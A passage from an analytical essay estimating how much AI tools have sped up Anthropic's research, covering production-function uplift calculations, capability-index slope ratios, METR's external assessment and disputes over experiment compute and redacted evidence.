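| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When σ is low, researchers soon have more code than they can use and move their hours to other work, so code output could have reached 8x only if AI had made coding extremely fast. When σ is high, researchers put most of their hours into code, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the 8x. The uplift is about the same in both cases because a large speedup when extra code adds little value is worth roughly as much as a small speedup when extra code adds a lot.

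The calculation also rules out some values of σ. A value of 0.3 is too low because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa considers implausible. If σ were 0, code output could not have more than doubled, however good the AI was.

The estimate is this stable only because code output happens to have risen about 8-fold. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate vanishes when output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, and grows as output moves away from that. If Anthropic's engineers were merging 50 times as much code, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.7x for σ = 0.5 and 13.5x for σ = 2. If code output keeps growing at its recent rate, the method will soon be much less informative.

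### Longer code and barely useful code

A line of code from an AI may be worth less than a line from a person. Kwa first accounts for AI speeding up work on low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, far more than work on high-stakes code, such as the program for a large training run. This lowers the estimate to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Ten programmers in METR's first trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the 8-fold increase in output by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts that extra lines inflate the 8x by more than a factor of about two. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times,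 and AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began.

Kwa suggests that some of the code written for Cadillac tasks may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. This discount compounds with the one for wordiness. If AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy and half of what remains after adjusting for that is worth nothing, the real increase in code is about 2.2-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas estimate drops to 1.5x. This case is plausible, since one METR employee attributed almost half the hours in a sample of pull requests to work that would not have existed without AI.

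Kwa still thinks an uplift below 2x is unlikely and puts the effect of coding agents alone at about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that researchers spend their time in whatever way gets the most research done. If they write more code because it has become fun, the 8x figure partly reflects what they enjoy. That figure also covers everyone who contributes code, including people who build products and do no research.

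### Adding experiment compute

Even researchers who really are 2.83 times as productive have to share the same chips, and Tadepalli points out that how useful either input is depends on how much a lab has of the other. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combines the two inputs in another Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of software progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling the pace through labor alone takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x. Kwa's 2.83x uplift would make software progress 1.77 times as fast. Kwa uses this to reconcile an uplift above 2x with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace.

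Redwood Research's formula covers only software progress. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to training compute, and faster researchers don't directly speed up the growth of training compute. If training compute grows as before, doubling the overall pace requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which takes an uplift of about 5.3x. Kwa applies the lower figure of 3.5x to Anthropic's safety threshold, but 5.3x seems the better comparison because the threshold concerns progress in aggregate capabilities.

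Growth in compute can contribute as much to research progress as AI does over the same period. Kwa estimates that tripling a lab's experiment compute every year speeds up its research about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew 8-fold over two years while uplift reached 3.5x, research would go 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI's share of that increase would be 43% on a logarithmic scale.

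### The exponent behind Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic made the same kind of conversion in the Mythos Preview system card. It combined the 4x figure from its staff survey with its "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output" and concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than 2x. It said that reaching 2x this way would require uplift roughly ten times larger than it had observed.

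Anthropic did not publish the elasticity, but we can derive one from the statement. If doubling the pace takes ten times 4x, or 40x, and the elasticity a is constant, then 40^a = 2 and a is about 0.19. Because "roughly an order of magnitude" is loose, a could be 0.23 if the factor is five, or 0.16 if it is twenty.

The survey's 4x makes progress 1.3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.19, and 2.1 times as fast with Redwood Research's 0.55. Both results are derived from the published figures, and Anthropic has endorsed neither. Part of the gap arises because one exponent is for overall progress and the other is for software progress. Applying Redwood Research's two-thirds weight for software throughout gives a software exponent of about 0.25 for Anthropic's statement, as in the table.

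| Exponent on labor | Software pace with 4x uplift | Overall pace with 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (derived from Anthropic) | 1.4x | 1.3x | 40x |
| 0.3 (low value, Redwood Research) | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 2.0x | 1.7x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 (main value, Redwood Research) | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 (high value, Redwood Research) | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

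With the staff's survey answer of 4x, AI would account for about 23% of Anthropic's progress using the exponent in the top row and 43% using Redwood Research's main value. The choice of exponent matters about as much here as whether the staff were right about the 4x.

Redwood Research is very skeptical that doubling the pace would take an uplift of 40x, and understands that under the AI Futures Project's model it would take around 8x. One innocent explanation it offers is that the survey mostly captured people's general impressions. In that case, Anthropic may have meant only that the pace would double by the time staff were answering "40x", whatever their true uplift was.

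### Evidence on the exponent

The published exponents are mostly informed guesses. Some evidence comes from interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers thought this 900-fold increase in mental labor might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

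If the exponent is constant, those answers imply a value between 0.10 and 0.44. But extra copies are less useful than extra speed. If only the 30-fold speed increase counted, the range would be 0.20 to 0.88. The interviews therefore fit Anthropic's implied exponent and Redwood Research's equally well. The interviewers also spoke to only five people, all from their own networks, and Redwood Research trusts its formula only for increases up to about 30-fold, far below 900-fold.

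Spending could be another guide to the exponents. Under Cobb-Douglas, a lab that can buy as much of each input as it likes at a fixed price will spend a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's exponent. If such a lab spent 80% of its research budget on chips and the rest on labor, its labor exponent would be 0.2. However, top researchers are scarce at any salary and chips arrive long after a lab orders them, so AI labs' spending shares may be far from the true exponents.

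The cleanest evidence would come from a lab where one input changed sharply while the other did not, such as one that received a large delivery of chips in a quarter with no new model. The lab could then measure how much faster its software improved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces regular figures on how much of the research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. Outsiders would need both sets of figures and a measure of software progress to estimate an exponent themselves.

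### Bottlenecks

Using the same exponent for any size of uplift is itself a strong assumption. Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labor can make progress arbitrarily fast on a fixed number of chips. In practice, a lab would eventually have every chip running the best experiment anyone could think of, and more labor would add very little.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) offers an economic model in which research consists of many tasks, some for people and some for machines. A parameter θ sets how much the worst-performing tasks hold back the rest. When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of what the tasks produce, which stays low if any large group of tasks stays slow. This is the same as σ = 0.5 in Kwa's CES function. An earlier study that Jones co-authored estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about −1, but it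 compared the people on research teams, not their machines.

If a field spends a third of its budget on machines and θ is −1, making those machines infinitely productive would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the delay from the machine tasks gives a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on the human tasks gives another factor of 1.5. If only half of the machine tasks improved, because the rest needed things like microscopes or buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

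AI speeds up progress much more when it takes over tasks from people. In Jones's example, infinitely capable machines that took over a quarter of the human tasks would make progress at most 4 times as fast. If they took over 90% of those tasks, the limit would be 225 times. The number of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them, and an AI that is superb at coding but useless at choosing experiments could speed up progress only to a limited extent.

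Anthropic shows signs of such bottlenecks. Human code review has become a constraint as the volume of code has grown, and staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The researchers Forethought interviewed saw compute as the main bottleneck, but said that small experiments are usually limited more by the time it takes to write the code, which AI reduces, than by the computing that limits large ones. Several thought better labor could still get more out of the same chips, for instance by catching subtle bugs or stopping hopeless runs early.

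Anthropic's 40x is also compatible with a model that has bottlenecks. If progress is the harmonic mean of labor and everything else, with about half the weight on labor, a 40x uplift still doubles the pace. But a 4x uplift makes progress 1.6 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for a constant exponent, and no uplift could push the pace much above 2x. So the 1.3x is only one of the answers compatible with what Anthropic published. Redwood Research thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a function with a ceiling like this.

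### Working backwards from doubled progress

Used in reverse, the same formulas give the uplift that would explain an observed acceleration. Cotra starts from METR's outside investigation, which found that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double to double total progress. Cotra estimates that software progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The lower figure applies to a lab that gets two-thirds of its progress from software, and the higher one to a lab that gets half. Cotra widens the range to 2x to 3x, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. If labor and experiment compute each have an exponent of 0.5, those numbers have to be squared, so uplift has to be between 4x and 9x.

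A 4x uplift would double the pace of software progress at first, but the uplift would have to grow to keep the pace doubled, because a faster lab uses up its easy ideas sooner. Suppose that six months at the old pace makes ideas hard enough to find that a lab needs 1.2 times the research effort to keep going, and that hiring and new chips normally supply the increase. At double the pace, the lab uses up a year's worth of ideas in those six months and needs 1.44 times the effort (1.2 × 1.2). Hiring and chips still supply only one factor of 1.2, so AI has to supply the other. With an exponent of 0.5, the uplift has to grow by a factor of 1.44, from 4x to 5.8x, within six months.

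Cotra concludes that Anthropic's uplift may now be about 10x, but calls the figure very uncertain. Cotra notes that it is close to the uplift of about 12x that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. Those reports are fairly weak support, because people have badly misjudged their own speedups before.

Researchers disagree about how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, fully automated research could keep accelerating even on a fixed number of chips. But the paper measures effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and those researchers also had more compute every year. Some of the improvement it attributes to added researchers may therefore have come from the added compute.

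The reverse calculation is also sensitive to compute. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires an initial uplift of 6.3x if experiment compute stayed on its old trend, but only 3.1x if the lab has twice as much experiment compute as that trend would have given it. Cotra's estimate therefore isn't independent evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because it assumes that AI caused most of it.

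The staff's estimated uplift of 12x allows a rough check. With Redwood Research's main exponent and a two-thirds weight on software, that uplift would make overall progress about 3 times as fast. With the exponent of 0.19 derived from Anthropic's statement, it would be 1.6 times as fast. The measured doubling falls between the two. The true exponent may also fall between the two used here, the staff may overestimate their uplift, or harder problems may already have offset part of the gain. A production function fits all three explanations equally well. It can show which combinations of uplift, compute and pace are consistent with each other, but researchers still have to measure the pace and find out what else changed.

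## Can a bend in the capability trend be traced to AI?

A developer can measure its pace of progress by scoring each finished model and plotting the scores by date. If the line gets steeper, the developer then looks for the cause. This top-down method doesn't require guesses about hours saved or elasticities, because the scores already reflect everything that affected the research. For the same reason, the developer can't isolate AI's contribution from the scores alone.

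### One scale for all models

Single benchmarks can't track long trends, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. A capability index instead combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks. Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, in the Mythos Preview system card and calibrated it on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

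Both indexes use item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. It places a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D on the same scale. In a simple version, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points above the benchmark scores 88% and a model 10 points below it scores 12%. A computer finds the values of C and D that best reproduce all the known scores, so an analyst can compare two models that took few of the same tests.

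The method works badly when every benchmark is easy for a model. With the same value of a, a model 20 points above a benchmark scores 98% and one 25 points above it scores 99%, so a few grading errors could hide the difference. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its AECI score less certain.

### The slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new high for the company. It chooses one of them as a breakpoint and fits a straight line to the scores on each side. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index rises twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

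Anthropic tried three breakpoints for Mythos Preview and found that growth was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the break as before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The second estimate depends almost entirely on the gap between two models, so a small change in their dates would change it a lot. Todd reads Anthropic's chart as showing six months of progress in two, a speedup of 3x. Todd allows that Mythos Preview might have needed another month before a full release, which would make the speedup 2x.

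Anthropic also recalculated the ratio without certain groups of benchmarks and models. It described the ratio as relatively stable under these checks, but concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. So there is decent evidence for a bend, but not enough to tell whether the pace had doubled.

### What a straight line rules out

Anthropic treats a straight capability trend as ruling out an AI-driven acceleration. If the trend bends, Anthropic has to investigate whether AI is the cause and whether the jump in capabilities means future progress will be faster too.

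A straight line is weaker evidence than this suggests, even if nothing else is slowing the company down. Doubling the earlier pace would add about 15 points a year, or less than 4 points in three months. Anthropic's 95% intervals for recent models extend about 4 points or more on either side of the estimate, so the company could miss a doubling for several months. Research also takes time to reach a finished model, so a straight line today is better evidence about last year's research than about this month's.

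The earlier slope is not a no-AI baseline either, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI tools before any of the recent breakpoints.

### Anthropic's case against an AI cause

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models available at the time. The public can't check this because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it gave external reviewers more information.

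The interviews also leave out much of what AI might have contributed. A researcher can usually remember whether a model suggested an idea, but can't usually tell how much later the idea would have worked without AI. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new training method unaided, and AI agents do enough of the debugging for the team to test it in March instead of June. AI would then have brought the advance forward by three months without suggesting the idea.

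Anthropic also argued that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came mostly from older models, because its staff first got wide access to an early version on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Outsiders can check this from the dates, but older models could still have caused the bend.

The third argument is that the staff's 4x estimate converts to a progress multiplier below 2x. Outsiders can't reproduce that conversion because Anthropic hasn't published the elasticity it used. The 4x is also the wrong number for explaining the bend, since it describes work with Mythos Preview, which had barely been available.

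The staff's estimates for older models make a better test. Todd reports that in February the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was a 2x gain from Opus 4.6. That would make overall progress 14% faster with the exponent derived from Anthropic's statement, and 31% faster with Redwood Research's main value. Even the smallest estimate of the bend is an 86% increase in slope (a ratio of 1.86), so AI would explain between a sixth and a little over a third of it, and less if AI was already helping before the breakpoint. This seems to be the best public argument against AI as the main cause, although it relies on an informal survey.

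Anthropic's remaining reason was that early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview had shrunk on inspection.

### Other explanations for the bend

The simplest rival explanation for the bend is that the model is larger. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. Price is an imperfect guide to size, since companies also charge what customers will pay. But an unusually large training run would produce capabilities sooner than otherwise, and Anthropic could not keep increasing the size of its runs at that rate. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also attributes the jump to the model's extra size.

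Anthropic may also have been catching up. It had been behind on the public ECI, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting what its rivals have already found. Anthropic's chart shows Mythos Preview above the company's own trend, while outside estimates put it on the industry's. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that these estimates are Anthropic's own scores converted to the public scale. The two results are compatible, and one would expect both if Anthropic were catching up.

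The choice of benchmarks could matter as much as either of these, and Anthropic considers it the greatest uncertainty in its measurement. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of the public index. If so, a lab that focused on coding would see a bend in the AECI even if it progressed steadily in other areas. Todd would still watch the AECI more closely, because coding and agent skills matter most for a feedback loop.

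The bend could also be a fluke, since it depends on a single model. Todd considers a fluke, catching up or a large training run more plausible than AI-accelerated research, but does not rule any of them out.

The capability trend has bent before without AI assistance. According to Todd, Epoch AI believes that the whole industry moved to a faster trend in early 2024. Coding agents were not yet much use then, and a year later AI tools still slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's first trial. A steeper trend is therefore weak evidence of AI assistance unless other evidence also points to it.

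### The models after Mythos Preview

Later models are a better test because the explanations predict different results for them. If AI assistance was causing progress to keep accelerating, new models should have risen further and further above the old line. If size caused the jump, Anthropic's smaller Opus models should have stayed on the old line. A human research advance would also produce a single jump, but the Opus models should have made the same jump once Anthropic had time to apply the advance to them.

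| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI (95% interval) | Compared with the line before Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | About 6 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 154.1 | About 1 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 155.5 | On the line |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | Above by a similar amount to Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Above |

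Anthropic recalculates the index for each new model, so small differences between these scores mean little. The scores for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are from May, when Anthropic used only 11 evaluations.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic admitted that it was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend, while Opus 4.7's score was within the margin of error of it. Opus 4.7 arrived too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. But staff working on both models presumably had much the same AI tools, so if those tools had caused the bend, Opus 4.7 should probably have been above the trend too. Its score fits the explanation based on size better.

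Mythos 5 advanced the frontier again, scoring about as far above the old trendline as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic interpreted the similar gap as evidence against a compounding acceleration, which it argued would have widened the gap. In effect, the trend had jumped once and then continued at its old slope. Anthropic's summary described Mythos 5 as on the expected trendline, which is true of its rate of improvement, but its score was still above the old line.

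The numbers fit this reading but don't establish it. The score rose 2.4 points in the nine weeks between the two Mythos models. It would have risen 2.3 points at the old pace of about 13.6 points a year, and 4.7 points at double that pace. Each score could easily be off by more than the difference between those two figures. METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". But METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and it relied partly on information from Anthropic.

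In July, Opus 5 got the highest score yet, but Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Including it would probably have lowered the slope ratio, since it scored only 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5 had more than six weeks earlier. But it scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.7 had 14 weeks earlier, which is about twice the old pace.

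Model size alone no longer explained the trend unless Opus 5 was larger than its predecessors. The trend would also be consistent with a human research advance that took a few months to reach the Opus models, or with AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's staff had by then been using Mythos-class models for five months, long enough for the help to start appearing in a finished product. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not interpret the result as a further change in slope.

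Anthropic relied partly on internal measures, which combine staff productivity estimates with data on AI use and output. These showed no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived, and the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgment. In June Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "well short" of a sustained doubling of its pace, and in July as "short" of one. Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, citing competition, so outsiders can't tell whether the wording changed because the data did.

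Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its September models. It wrote that Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends". That is only partly reassuring, because a steadily rising ability would eventually cross the threshold while staying on trend. For Opus 5.5, on September 22, Anthropic again reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

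METR (2026) made a preliminary evaluation of Opus 5.5, with ten business days of access, and let Anthropic review and edit the published summary. It asked separately whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research now and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Separating these questions is a sensible way to handle the lag, because a capability index can help answer the one about the past, but until later models arrive, only tests of the model and evidence from its early use can help answer the one about the present. METR followed this with an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026.

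## What did the outside investigation of Anthropic find?

METR published its assessment on November 5, 2026. Its investigators had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and did about as much work as 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR that also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

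Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Most but not all of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

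The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 times, and Mowshowitz attributes the increase to the newer, unreleased models. He thinks these models also rule out a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old slope, which one could still argue for from the public models alone.

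The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because the result also depends on how METR does the analysis. Under alternative choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x is probably an overestimate. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4x is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

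These figures mostly describe tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that it is unclear how well they apply to more complex work, which would include much of AI research.

Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report that August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup had plausibly passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic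 risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration in the autumn of 2026, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025, so AI may have done more to keep Anthropic's pace high than to raise it.

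If AI caused 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, it accounts for about 38% of current progress (80% of the extra 0.9, divided by 1.9). AI's share would be much smaller if the acceleration were much smaller.

| Estimate of the acceleration | AI's share of current progress, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest across analysis choices) | 7% |
| 1.4x (all developers included) | 23% |
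| 1.5x (bottom of the confidence interval) | 27% |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 38% |
| 2.8x (top of the confidence interval) | 51% |

These shares exclude AI's contribution to the earlier pace. They are also based on the assumption that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused only half of a 1.9x acceleration, its share of current progress would be 24%.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, writes that Anthropic had METR's reasons for the attribution redacted. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic says it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers".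 This is believable, since a detailed account of what sped up Anthropic's research would help its rivals.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but not how strongly that evidence supports crediting AI with research progress.

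The missing evidence might not resolve the question even if Anthropic released it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are significantly uncertain about how to combine it. The 80% figure is best treated as the judgment of informed people who saw unusually good data. In its proposal for measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If one of them estimated AI's share from the same evidence without first consulting METR, the public could compare the two estimates to see how much they depend on the evaluator.

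### Larger training runs and reinforcement learning

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote, consistent with this, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many of these models used far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

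Kaplan's account makes it less likely that the 2026 models were better mainly because they were bigger, though "most" means the Mythos models could be exceptions. It supports METR's claim less strongly because that claim is about growth, and training runs could have grown faster than before even if every run was under 10^26 operations.

If Kaplan is right, the acceleration came mostly through software progress, but it remains to be shown what sped that up. AI assistance isn't the only possible cause, since Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

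One possible explanation is a change in training methods. In a comment on METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a discussion thread opened in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist starts from the industry-wide speedup in capability progress in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering.

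nostalgebraist separated the trend by company and found that the 2024 change was an acceleration in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend did not accelerate until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

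This is a serious objection. It explains why Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, when METR also thinks other factors mattered. It might also explain why including all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x, since some of them had sped up earlier. OpenAI's trend stayed steep after its change, so Anthropic's continued fast progress a year later is weak evidence that AI assistance has since become the cause. METR did see internal data on reinforcement learning and may have a good answer, but its reasons are redacted.

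Kaplan's article includes Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. This allows a partial test of whether reinforcement learning is the whole explanation. If it were, Anthropic's capability index would rise faster while its loss kept falling at the old rate. If AI were speeding up research in general, the loss should fall faster too. According to 机器之心, an unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. That counts a little against reinforcement learning as the only cause. But this is only one model, it appeared after METR had finished, and better ideas from people or a larger training run could also have lowered its loss.

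### The dispute over experiment compute

The most developed criticism of the 80% figure is about experiment compute, meaning the chips Anthropic uses for research. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, which is a separate input. Tadepalli argued on November 28 that experiment compute probably grew along with the uplift from AI, and that counting it brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

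The argument starts from Redwood Research's formula for software progress, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, each extra chip becomes worth more, because under this formula its value depends only on the ratio of compute to labor, which has fallen. If the cost per chip stays constant, the lab does best to add chips until it has K times as many, which restores the old ratio. Research then goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

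On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from AI and 45% from the additional compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the essay, reports these figures along with supporting remarks from Anthropic's staff. Code no longer limited one researcher, who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

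METR also said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this, but thinks the reason is that Anthropic can add compute when it needs to.

Tadepalli concedes that the cost of compute is unlikely to be constant. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or divert them from training and paying customers, and both options probably get more expensive as it adds compute. If the cost of one more unit of compute is proportional to compute^η, the lab stops adding compute at K^(0.55/(0.55 + η)) times its old amount. AI's share of the joint gain is then (0.55 + η)/(1 + η).

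| Cost of the next unit after compute doubles | AI's share of the joint gain from AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration, with 20% from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 times as high | 63% | 50% |
| 2 times as high | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That would be a very steep rise, and it corresponds to the middle column, which counts no causes besides AI and compute. But METR was more confident in "a majority" than in 80%, and AI keeps a majority in the right-hand column if the cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling. The rise would have to be steeper than that if labor and compute are poor substitutes for each other, as the staff's remarks suggest.

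The same is true of the objection that Anthropic could not reallocate its compute quickly enough. This objection restores the 80% figure only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that implausible, since frontier labs worry about compute allocation constantly. But AI would still have caused more than half of the acceleration if Anthropic had made less than about 73% of the adjustment, which is plausible for a company waiting for data centers. The criticism therefore weakens the 80% figure more than it weakens METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

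One could also defend METR by assuming a larger exponent on labor, perhaps 0.9. But Tadepalli cites estimates from Epoch AI that research staff cost less than research compute, which would suggest an exponent below 0.55. Spending is only a rough guide to the exponents, but it doesn't support one as high as 0.9.

The calculation's bigger weakness is that the growth in experiment compute is inferred from Anthropic's incentives. Experiment compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth helped maintain the old pace of progress, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration. Josh You's estimate that Anthropic's compute spending rises fourfold a year doesn't show whether experiment compute grew faster, because that spending includes the chips that serve customers. Anthropic has now published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. Similar snapshots going back to 2024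 would show whether research got an unusual increase.

### Does compute that AI made worthwhile count as AI's contribution?

Suppose Tadepalli is right about the chips, and the pace doubles, with 80% of the increase due to AI and the compute it prompted. Without either, the pace would be 1.2 times the original, so together they multiply it by 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2). By the formula, AI itself contributes a factor of 1.32 (1.67^0.55) and the compute a factor of 1.26 (1.67^0.45).

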